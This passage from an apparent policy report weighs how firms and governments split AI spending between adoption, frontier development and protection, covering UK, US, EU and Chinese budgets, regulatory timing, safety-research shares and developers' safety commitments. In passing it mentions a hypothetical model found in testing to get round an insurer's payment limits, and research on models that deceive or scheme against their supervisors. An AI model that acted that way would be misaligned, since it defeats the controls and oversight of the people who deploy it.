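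Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, a range that includes that figure. The insurer's own probability should be lower, since it also has to deal with regulators, contracts and staff training before a model can pay claims. Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, would probably choose a figure far below 46 per cent.

Building today's AI work so that it carries over to later systems can matter more than the forecast. Suppose the insurer builds the extension so that the new system can use its data connections and payment controls, and the extension stays worth $1.2 million a year for all five years. More preparation would then be the better use of the $4 million only if the chance of the short timeline exceeded about 88 per cent. If engineers can make the extension reusable in this way for a few hundred thousand dollars, their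 work will help the decision more than another month of debate about AGI.

Competition from rivals changes the answer less. If the insurer would lose $500,000 a year in customers by not extending the agent, for as long as the agent is in use, the threshold rises from 46 to 66 per cent. The estimate for severe disruption is the least reliable number in the example because insurers have no record of such events. The basic plan is still worth buying if the chance of severe disruption over five years is above about 3.3 per cent.

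The insurer could also commit the $6 million in January and hold the rest for six months. Knowing by then which timeline was right would be worth about $1.9 million to an insurer that had started at 46 per cent. The delay would lose $600,000 of savings on the long timeline, and perhaps some of the benefit of preparing early on the short one. Real evidence will be much less clear, but it would not have to be perfect to justify the wait.

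The file of test cases can provide some of this evidence. The insurer could include 200 disputed injury claims that today's models handle badly and run every major new model on them. It might decide in advance to spend the $4 million on data and disruption plans if any model matches experienced staff on at least half of the claims by June, and to extend the agent if none matches them on more than a fifth. For results in between, it could extend the agent only to the types of claim where the first stage has already saved money.

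## How governments divide their budgets and plans

Governments face much the same choice as the insurer, but they mostly pay others to use or build AI. They can speed up diffusion by subsidising firms that adopt today's systems. They can support frontier development by paying for computing centres and investing in local AI companies. They can fund protection through testing and security, or set binding rules for companies.

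### What four governments pay for

Britain's figures are the easiest to sort by purpose. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* says the country aims to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7. In June 2026 the government announced more than £200 million towards this goal. The government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists £100 million for Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps them with skills. Another £53 million will go to other schemes, including more "Tech Towns" like the one in Barnsley.

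Much more money goes to companies and hardware. In a House of Lords debate that same month, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister counted £1.6 billion for AI capabilities under British control, made up of £500 million to invest in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The plan's largest item is a £750 million national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

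Britain's main spending on protection goes to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million in the 2025 settlement, out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, along with £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the other items in the announcement came to £206 million, about half the £415 million for security.

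The institute's £360 million is well above the June adoption package, which is surprising given that the government wants to lead on adoption. But other budgets also pay for adoption, including a £187 million programme for digital and AI skills. Companies are contributing to protection too, with OpenAI and Anthropic giving a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits and other support, twice what the government is putting in. The laboratory will therefore depend heavily on companies whose models could increase biological risks.

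In the United States, the closest equivalent to Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's 2026 budget as $11 million, while US House members (2026) put it at $10 million. The White House has asked for $28 million for 2027. CAISI would use the money to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also to promote the adoption of American AI abroad, so not all of it would go towards protection.

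The same request would end the $175 million Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their products and processes, according to House Appropriations Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Such firms tend to have few engineers of their own to install new technology, though the partnership is not an AI programme. Ending it would save ten times the increase for CAISI. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports a cut of about $707 million at the main civilian cyber defence agency. The United States could therefore become less able to defend against dangerous abilities in AI models even as it improves at finding them.

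Congress may not agree to any of this. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the House's draft budget keeps the manufacturing programme and that final funding levels were still unsettled in November. Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, although it expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

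The European Union's main plan for spreading the use of AI is the Apply AI strategy of October 2025. The European Commission is putting about €1 billion from existing programmes into it, according to Euronews (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Adoption Bet* reports that fewer than 14 per cent of EU businesses use AI. The EU's target for 2030 is 75 per cent, but the 2022 decision behind it also counts firms that use cloud computing or big data, which makes it easier to meet. The EU has about 1.5 million firms with ten or more workers, so raising AI use alone from 14 to 75 per cent would mean persuading roughly 900,000 of them. The €1 billion would provide about €1,100 for each, which might buy a short training course, but firms would have to pay for any serious reorganisation themselves.

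The EU plans to put far more into gigafactories, large computing centres for training and running advanced models. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports plans to build seven for about €30 billion. The Commission expects private investors to share the cost, and has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. If each chip were 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, the seven centres together would have about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

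In its AI Plus guideline of August 2025, China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027. The guideline aims to spread AI through six broad fields, including industry and public administration. Its other goals for 2027 have no numbers in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For example, AI's core industries should be "growing rapidly".

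The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that China has not explained how it will measure penetration. Suppose that 80 out of 100 small factories own a phone with an AI assistant, 30 use one for work and 5 have changed how they make something. China would meet its target if it counted ownership, but would gain very little output. The guideline sets no budget for its targets. China funds frontier development separately, including through a national AI investment fund that began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion).

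| Programme | Main purpose | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI Plus | Diffusion | None given | Targets for 2027 |
| EU, Apply AI | Diffusion | About €1bn | Money from existing programmes |
| EU, gigafactories | Frontier development | About €30bn | Plan, public and private money |
| UK, June adoption package | Diffusion | Over £200m | Announced package |
| UK, company fund and hardware plan | Frontier development | Up to £1.66bn | Several announcements combined |
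| UK, AI Security Institute | Protection | £360m | Multi-year settlement plus October's addition |
| UK, other October security items | Protection | £295m | Announced package |
| US, AI in government-backed science | Diffusion into research | $5bn | Pledge |
| US, manufacturing partnership | Diffusion | $175m | Budget for 2026 |
| US, CAISI | Protection | $11m | Budget for 2026 |

The two testing bodies are the easiest to compare. Britain's has £240 million over the three or four years of its settlement, which is £60 million to £80 million a year, or about $80 million to $107 million. That is seven to ten times CAISI's budget, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. CAISI's budget is also far smaller than those of the companies it tests. If Anthropic's safety work uses about $30 million of compute a week, CAISI's annual budget would cover less than three days of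 it.

Most of the other sums are not comparable. Some cover one year and others several, the gigafactory figure includes private money, and the same money may be counted in more than one British announcement. Budgets also omit the effects of regulation. The EU's AI Act makes companies pay for much of their own testing and record-keeping, so the EU may get considerable protection at little cost to its own budget. American military and intelligence agencies also study AI threats, so CAISI's budget understates what the United States spends on studying these threats.

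### Whether spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Britain and the EU both appear to put more into chips and computing centres than into helping firms use AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives reasons to doubt that priority in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general purpose technology changes the balance of power between countries mainly by raising productivity across many industries, which takes decades. In his view, the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each industry, even if another country invented it.

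Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and improve iron machinery. In the second, the United States became the leading economic power even though Germany dominated the new chemical industry. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the third, the United States kept its economic lead even though Japan moved ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. Ding attributes this largely to America's much bigger supply of software engineers, who put computers to use throughout the economy.

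Wide adoption of AI can raise a country's output more than having better AI. In a hypothetical example, a country's AI raises output by 20 per cent in the firms that use it, but those firms make up only 15 per cent of the economy, so total output rises by 3 per cent. A rival whose weaker AI raises users' output by 15 per cent would gain 9 per cent if those users made up 60 per cent of its economy. To match that gain without spreading its AI further, the first country would need a system that raised users' output by 60 per cent.

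Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other differences between these countries. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan suffered a crash in property and share prices. But the German and Japanese cases are good evidence that leading the newest industry does not guarantee wider economic leadership. Ding found in earlier work that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, AI Plus addresses a real weakness, provided officials measure changes in how firms work rather than device sales.

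### When a lead could be decisive

Others accept this history but doubt that AI will repeat it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if AI can recursively improve itself, a lead of a year or two could bring a military advantage as overwhelming as that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies. Electric motors were of little use until engineers had redesigned factories around them, but sufficiently capable AI could do much of the redesign needed for its own adoption, so a shortage of engineers would cause less delay.

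This argument depends on the lead growing. Suppose two countries' best models both double the length of task they can handle every 3.6 months, METR's current figure. A country six months ahead would have models that handle tasks about three times as long, and that ratio would stay the same. If automated research halved the leader's doubling time for a year while its rival's did not change, the leader's models would end the year handling tasks about 32 times as long. A government that expects this has a strong reason to favour frontier development, because a few years of slow adoption would harm it much less than falling so far behind.

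Several things could prevent it. Davidson thinks compute might limit automated research. Rivals could also copy or steal the leader's methods. Even a large lead in weapons may be hard to use. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither stopped the Soviet Union from building its own nor forced it out of Eastern Europe. Armed forces also have to buy equipment, train people and change their procedures, so diffusion still matters in war.

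The United States and China have the strongest case for chasing a decisive lead. Britain and the EU are unlikely to win such a race, because their spending would buy only a small part of the computing power that one American developer uses. Their computing centres make more sense as insurance against a foreign supplier raising its prices or withdrawing its service. A country that can run good models at home can keep its hospitals and public offices working, even if those models are not the best in the world.

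### Policies that pay on any timeline

Ministers have to decide before they know which side is right. In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes. A government that prepares too little may face dangerous systems without safeguards, while one that prepares too much takes money from present needs, and its rules may burden small companies more than large ones. Sarma and colleagues also note that the fear of disaster can justify almost any amount of precaution.

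One approach is to separate policies that are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives from those that depend on its timing. The first group includes building technical expertise in government, evaluating AI systems, tracking AI progress, and setting up forums for international coordination. The second includes strict safety requirements, which assume transformative AI is near, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs before acting, which assumes it is not. Under this approach, governments would fund the first group now and state the forecast behind any policy in the second.

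Britain's AI Security Institute belongs in the first group. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the department that runs it (DSIT, 2026). The minister said in the House of Lords debate that the institute also had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Its staff could still look for weaknesses in products that millions of people use even if AI progress stopped. If progress accelerated, the government would already have experts and access to the models, neither of which it could acquire in a few weeks.

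Bridge AI is harder to classify. Teaching a firm to keep good records and check an AI system's work counts as readiness, which is useful on any timeline. A subsidy for installing a particular product is worthwhile only if the timeline is long or upgrade capture is high. Officials could favour the first kind of help by asking applicants what they would keep if they changed AI models.

Sarma and colleagues say that support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline, because both take years to build. This argument is less convincing for a particular machine, such as Britain's supercomputer. On the shortest forecasts, a machine that takes three years to build would arrive after transformative AI. On a long timeline, its power supply and trained staff would remain valuable, but the government would have to replace the chips several times, and they account for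 £400 million, more than half of the supercomputer's funding.

The classification also doesn't determine how much to spend. CAISI's work is useful on any timeline with a budget of either $11 million or $28 million. Choosing between the two requires estimating the risk and how far extra spending would reduce it, as in Jones's model.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest different triggers for different policies. Governments should introduce security measures when a model first shows a dangerous ability, because waiting until it is on sale may be too late. They can base jobs policies on actual changes in employment and wages, but must build the systems for retraining and supporting workers years earlier. Britain's AI Economics Institute, which has £23 million over three years, is meant to track AI's effects on jobs. It could warn ministers that many people need help, but the warning would be of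 little use if those systems weren't ready.

### Whether regulators gain by waiting

Governments also have to decide when to make rules, which cost them little but can cost companies a great deal. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, applies real-options theory to this decision, treating a regulator's authority as an option the regulator can hold until it knows more. Rinehart argues that governments can still act while they wait. American federal bodies already have more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as general powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

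The EU's experience partly supports him. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them later, and the release of ChatGPT made the gap obvious. A law passed quickly in 2021 would have missed the models that now matter most. But lawmakers could correct the draft because they had already started work on it, so governments can begin preparing a rule early and still leave its contents open to change.

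A simple example shows when waiting pays. Suppose a rule would cost companies £100 million that they could never recover. There is a 40 per cent chance that the danger it addresses is real, in which case it would prevent £100 million of harm in the first year and £300 million later. Acting now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 100, or £60 million. If the government will know in a year whether the danger is real, waiting is worth 0.4 × (300 − 100), or £80 million. Ignoring interest, and provided the rule would still be worthwhile in a year if the danger proved real, waiting is better when

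(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *c* is the cost of the rule and *h* is the harm it would prevent during the wait. The left-hand side is the expected saving from not imposing a useless rule. In the example, waiting is better if the harm in the first year is below £150 million.

Waiting for evidence is sensible for many everyday problems, such as a shopping assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong product, because a year's delay does little harm and companies can compensate customers. With a danger that could kill many people, *h* includes losses that no later rule can reverse. Even if the chance of the danger were only 1 per cent, a £100 million rule would be worth passing at once if it prevented more than £9.9 billion of harm during the wait. A severe pandemic could easily do more damage than that.

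The example also assumes that the government will learn the answer within a year. If the chance of this is only 50%, and the government otherwise passes the rule a year late without knowing the answer, waiting is worth £50 million, less than acting now. Waiting is better only if the chance of learning is above two-thirds. Spending on a body such as CAISI can make it more reasonable to delay a rule, because its tests help the government learn. A government that argued for patience while cutting the testing budget would remove much of the benefit of waiting.

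Rinehart answers people worried about existential risk by arguing that detection is more important than prevention. Detection works only if someone can act on what the testers find. A company can exercise a financial option in a day, but a legislature may need years to pass a law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from first draft to entry into force. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Even small changes take time. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding cleared a House committee in June 2026, but a committee vote is an early step.

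The type of rule matters as much as when it is passed. A duty to report serious incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, and it produces evidence, so a government gains little by delaying it. A rule that requires a particular safety technique could force companies to keep using it after it becomes obsolete, so it needs stronger evidence or an expiry date. For the gravest dangers, a legislature could pass emergency powers now and let ministers use them only after a specified test result, such as a finding that a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a pathogen. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, because experts often disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The law could instead require ministers to decide within thirty days of the result whether to use the powers, and to publish their reasons.

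## Whether present use draws attention away from future risks

Emergency powers that depend on a test result are useful only if someone with authority notices the result and has time to act on it. One fear about how attention is divided is that talk of distant catastrophe hides the harm AI does now, for example through biased decisions or deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

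The opposite fear is that organisations pursuing present returns will overlook the danger from later systems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenue from frontier models, the most capable ones, grew by more than 400 per cent in a year. The document came out of a meeting Singapore held in May 2026 to encourage investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with the models' capabilities. Both fears could be justified at once, because an organisation that thinks mostly about revenue may neglect both present and future victims.

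### Why attention is scarce

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, explains a firm's behaviour by what its decision-makers attend to. They can concentrate on only a few matters at a time, and they act on those. Their focus depends less on their personalities than on their situation, which the firm shapes through its rules, resources and working relationships. Attention covers both issues, such as threats or opportunities, and answers, such as projects that might deal with them.

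Ocasio illustrates how situations affect attention with field experiments on littering. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, because it drew their attention to the rule against littering. Similarly, one visible failure may make a board think more about AI risk than a record with no failures would.

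Suppose an insurer's managers see figures on AI claims handling every Monday, while its risk committee meets four times a year. In April, an engineer finds in a test that a new model can get round the payment limits. If the committee next meets in July, the firm will ignore the danger for three months without anyone having decided to. Ocasio defines strategy as a pattern of attention. By that definition, a firm that mentions AI safety in its published strategy but never discusses it in meetings has no strategy for it.

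Routine leaves more attention for future risks, because well-practised tasks need little of it. For example, a fixed limit on what a claims agent can pay out protects the insurer without anyone having to think about it. But a routine covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, and preparing for much more capable AI means looking for dangers they didn't foresee.

### What people worry about after reading of catastrophe

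Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

Participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

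The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
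| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made participants think AI was more capable of causing one. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The only sign of distraction is in the second experiment, where this concern fell by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about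 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

These experiments do not test whether returns from today's AI draw managers' attention away from future risks. To test that, researchers would have to give managers a reason to care about this year's revenue, then measure how much the managers thought about later systems. One group read about AI's benefits, but reading a positive headline is very different from having a bonus that depends on sales.

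Survey ratings also don't show how people would divide a limited budget. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with $10 million cannot spend $9 million on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is mostly sceptical of the distraction argument, but accepts that talk of existential risk could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet and plays down current harms.

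Talking about present harms may be the better way to interest people in AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Talking about these concerns could help safety advocates win support, but voters who want their jobs protected will not necessarily back research on controlling future models.

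### Safety's share of research

Published research shows how people divide their effort better than survey answers do, because every paper takes working time. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers, meaning those about misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar dangers, rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

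This is better evidence that institutions may be neglecting present harms than the experiments are, but it has two weaknesses. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as those about harm to people and groups, so some of the gap between 11 and 78 per cent follows from the definitions. Safety research can also overtake ethics research without displacing it, because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

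Silva and Oduro's evidence from company rules is more direct. Most leading developers' safety frameworks require action when a model becomes dangerous in areas such as biological weapons or hacking, but not when it treats racial groups differently. They found two exceptions, at Nvidia and Cohere. A developer could therefore follow its own framework while selling a model that discriminates, although other company rules or the law might prevent this.

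The growth of safety research is also evidence against a simple version of the opposite fear, that present use of AI draws attention away from future risks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts papers at three leading machine learning conferences and finds that safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Commercial use of AI boomed over the same period, so it did not stop academic interest in safety from growing.

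But much of this work also helps sell present products. More than half of the 2,328 safety papers are about training models to behave as intended, testing them with hostile prompts, making them resist attack, or adding safeguards. A company needs all of these for an ordinary chatbot. Only 34 papers are mainly about deception and scheming by models, and nine about control, the problem of keeping people safe from a model that may be working against them. These subjects are probably less neglected than the conference papers suggest, since many safety researchers publish in reports and blog posts instead.

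ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research in data up to 2023, even with a very broad definition of safety.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that safety and reliability accounted for 20 per cent of leading AI companies' papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 14 per cent of academic papers. The companies' figure probably overstates how much of their effort goes into safety, because they have good reason to publish their safety research and keep their best training methods secret.

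*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) finds that safety's share of published work was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, contrary to the two companies' reputations. A language model classified the publications by title alone, and a short blog post counted as much as a year's research. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company began to write more about its products.

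Spending would be a better measure, but there is no reliable estimate of the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of developers' expenses does not list safety separately. The closest substitute is Anthropic's estimate that 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety during one week in July.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that only use AI publish little research, but those with shares traded in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, it rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025, according to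 The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

Most of these warnings concern the company's own near future. An earlier count, The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), found that 38 per cent of S&P 500 companies mentioned damage to their reputation and 20 per cent mentioned cybersecurity. Forty-five companies warned that AI projects might harm their reputation by failing to deliver promised results.

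Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI risk statements of 50 companies closely, including the ten largest American technology companies. On average, each report had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks such as adopting AI too slowly, and five on harm to society. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their livelihoods to AI. The large technology companies tended to attribute social harms to misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part in them.

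Some companies have begun to mention AI much more capable than today's. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found 29 companies that had used the language of AGI in filings since January 2023, 21 of which started after June 2025. By comparison, 437 of 515 large companies mentioned AI of some kind in annual reports filed in 2026. But mentions of AGI aren't necessarily warnings. In a July 2025 earnings release that Meta filed with the regulator, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone". The count of 29 is therefore a sign that companies expect such systems or want to sell them, but it is weak evidence of whether they are preparing for the dangers.

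If a company's 10-K doesn't mention a future AI risk, that is also weak evidence that the company has ignored it. The law requires companies to disclose risks to themselves, and a disaster that affected everybody might not count as one. Lee points out in *What Corporate America Fears About AI* that lawyers also write these sections defensively and with an eye on what other companies have written. A firm can copy a paragraph about AI from a competitor without anybody on its board having discussed it.

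Ocasio's theory suggests looking instead at who is responsible for paying attention. Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, reports that the shareholder adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found only 245, about 8 per cent, that disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. In 2025, S&P 500 companies credited 51 per cent of their directors with expertise in technology but only 2.7 per cent with expertise in AI. Some boards surely oversee AI without disclosing it, but the number of companies that warn investors about AI has grown much faster than the number that say who on the board is responsible for it.

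### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Developers have thought about future danger far more than most companies, so their records are evidence of what happens when protecting against it competes with other work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

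Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute, while the company was growing fast. If OpenAI had provided 5 per cent of its 2023 compute each year while its total compute tripled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.2 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its promise even as safety became a negligible part of its research. A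 promised percentage of each quarter's compute would have grown with the company's total and been easier to check.

The team could also request extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior executives routinely refused. Most of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

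Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn interprets as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on later ones. Such a shift is a defensible research strategy, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to provide the compute it had publicly promised.

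### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

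Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

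That argument depends on how a pause would affect rivals. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3 per cent chance, so the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3 per cent. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from the rival's model above 4 per cent, perhaps because the careful developer can no longer influence regulation or show that safer methods are practical. This could happen, but Anthropic would need evidence that it would, because a company that profits from continuing has an obvious reason to believe it.

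A promise to pause if competitors did the same would largely avoid the problem. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, so the public may learn more about the dangers even though Anthropic no longer promises to stop. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, which shows how easily a company can change its own rules.

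Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it "not a safe AI company" and said it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done instead.

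Both companies had noticed the danger. OpenAI's executives considered the requests for chips and refused them, and Anthropic publicly explained why it would no longer promise to pause. The problem was their incentives rather than a lack of attention, and more board discussion of AI risk might not have changed either decision. Anthropic was competing to build the next generation of models as well as to sell the current one, so protection lost out partly to frontier development.

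Outside enforcement can change those incentives. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI cannot withdraw this duty as easily as a promise on its website, but the duty does not require it to reserve any particular amount of compute for safety.

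### What deployment can reveal

Altman and Brockman's preference for a tight feedback loop suggests a more general defence of present use, which is that developers may find faults in deployed systems that laboratory work misses. Gans thinks faster adoption can sometimes be safer for the same reason. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. A laboratory that tests 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

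A health-care algorithm that Silva and Oduro cite is a good example. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the algorithm, already in use in American hospitals, referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers had used the cost of past treatment as a measure of need, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. The algorithm could pass an accuracy test by predicting costs well. The fault became clear when researchers compared its scores with patients' actual health.

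Hospitals had been using the algorithm for years by then, and the problem came to light only when someone studied the results. Companies seem to give this work little priority. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that risks after deployment were consistently a minor subject in their published research. A developer that justifies rapid release by what it will learn should be able to say who is looking for faults, what data they can see and whether they can stop the release.

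Deployment also reveals only the faults of present systems, and some of those may change as models improve. If a model is too weak to deceive its supervisors, a developer cannot learn from deploying it whether the same supervision would catch a stronger model. The Superalignment team tried to study that problem before it became urgent, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Customers had not asked for this work, and it was the kind for which the team struggled to get chips.

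## Who gains from each choice

Customers had little reason to ask for the Superalignment team's work, because most of the people it might have protected had never bought anything from OpenAI. Protection helps people whether or not they paid for it, which is one reason Jones expects AI developers to spend too little on it.

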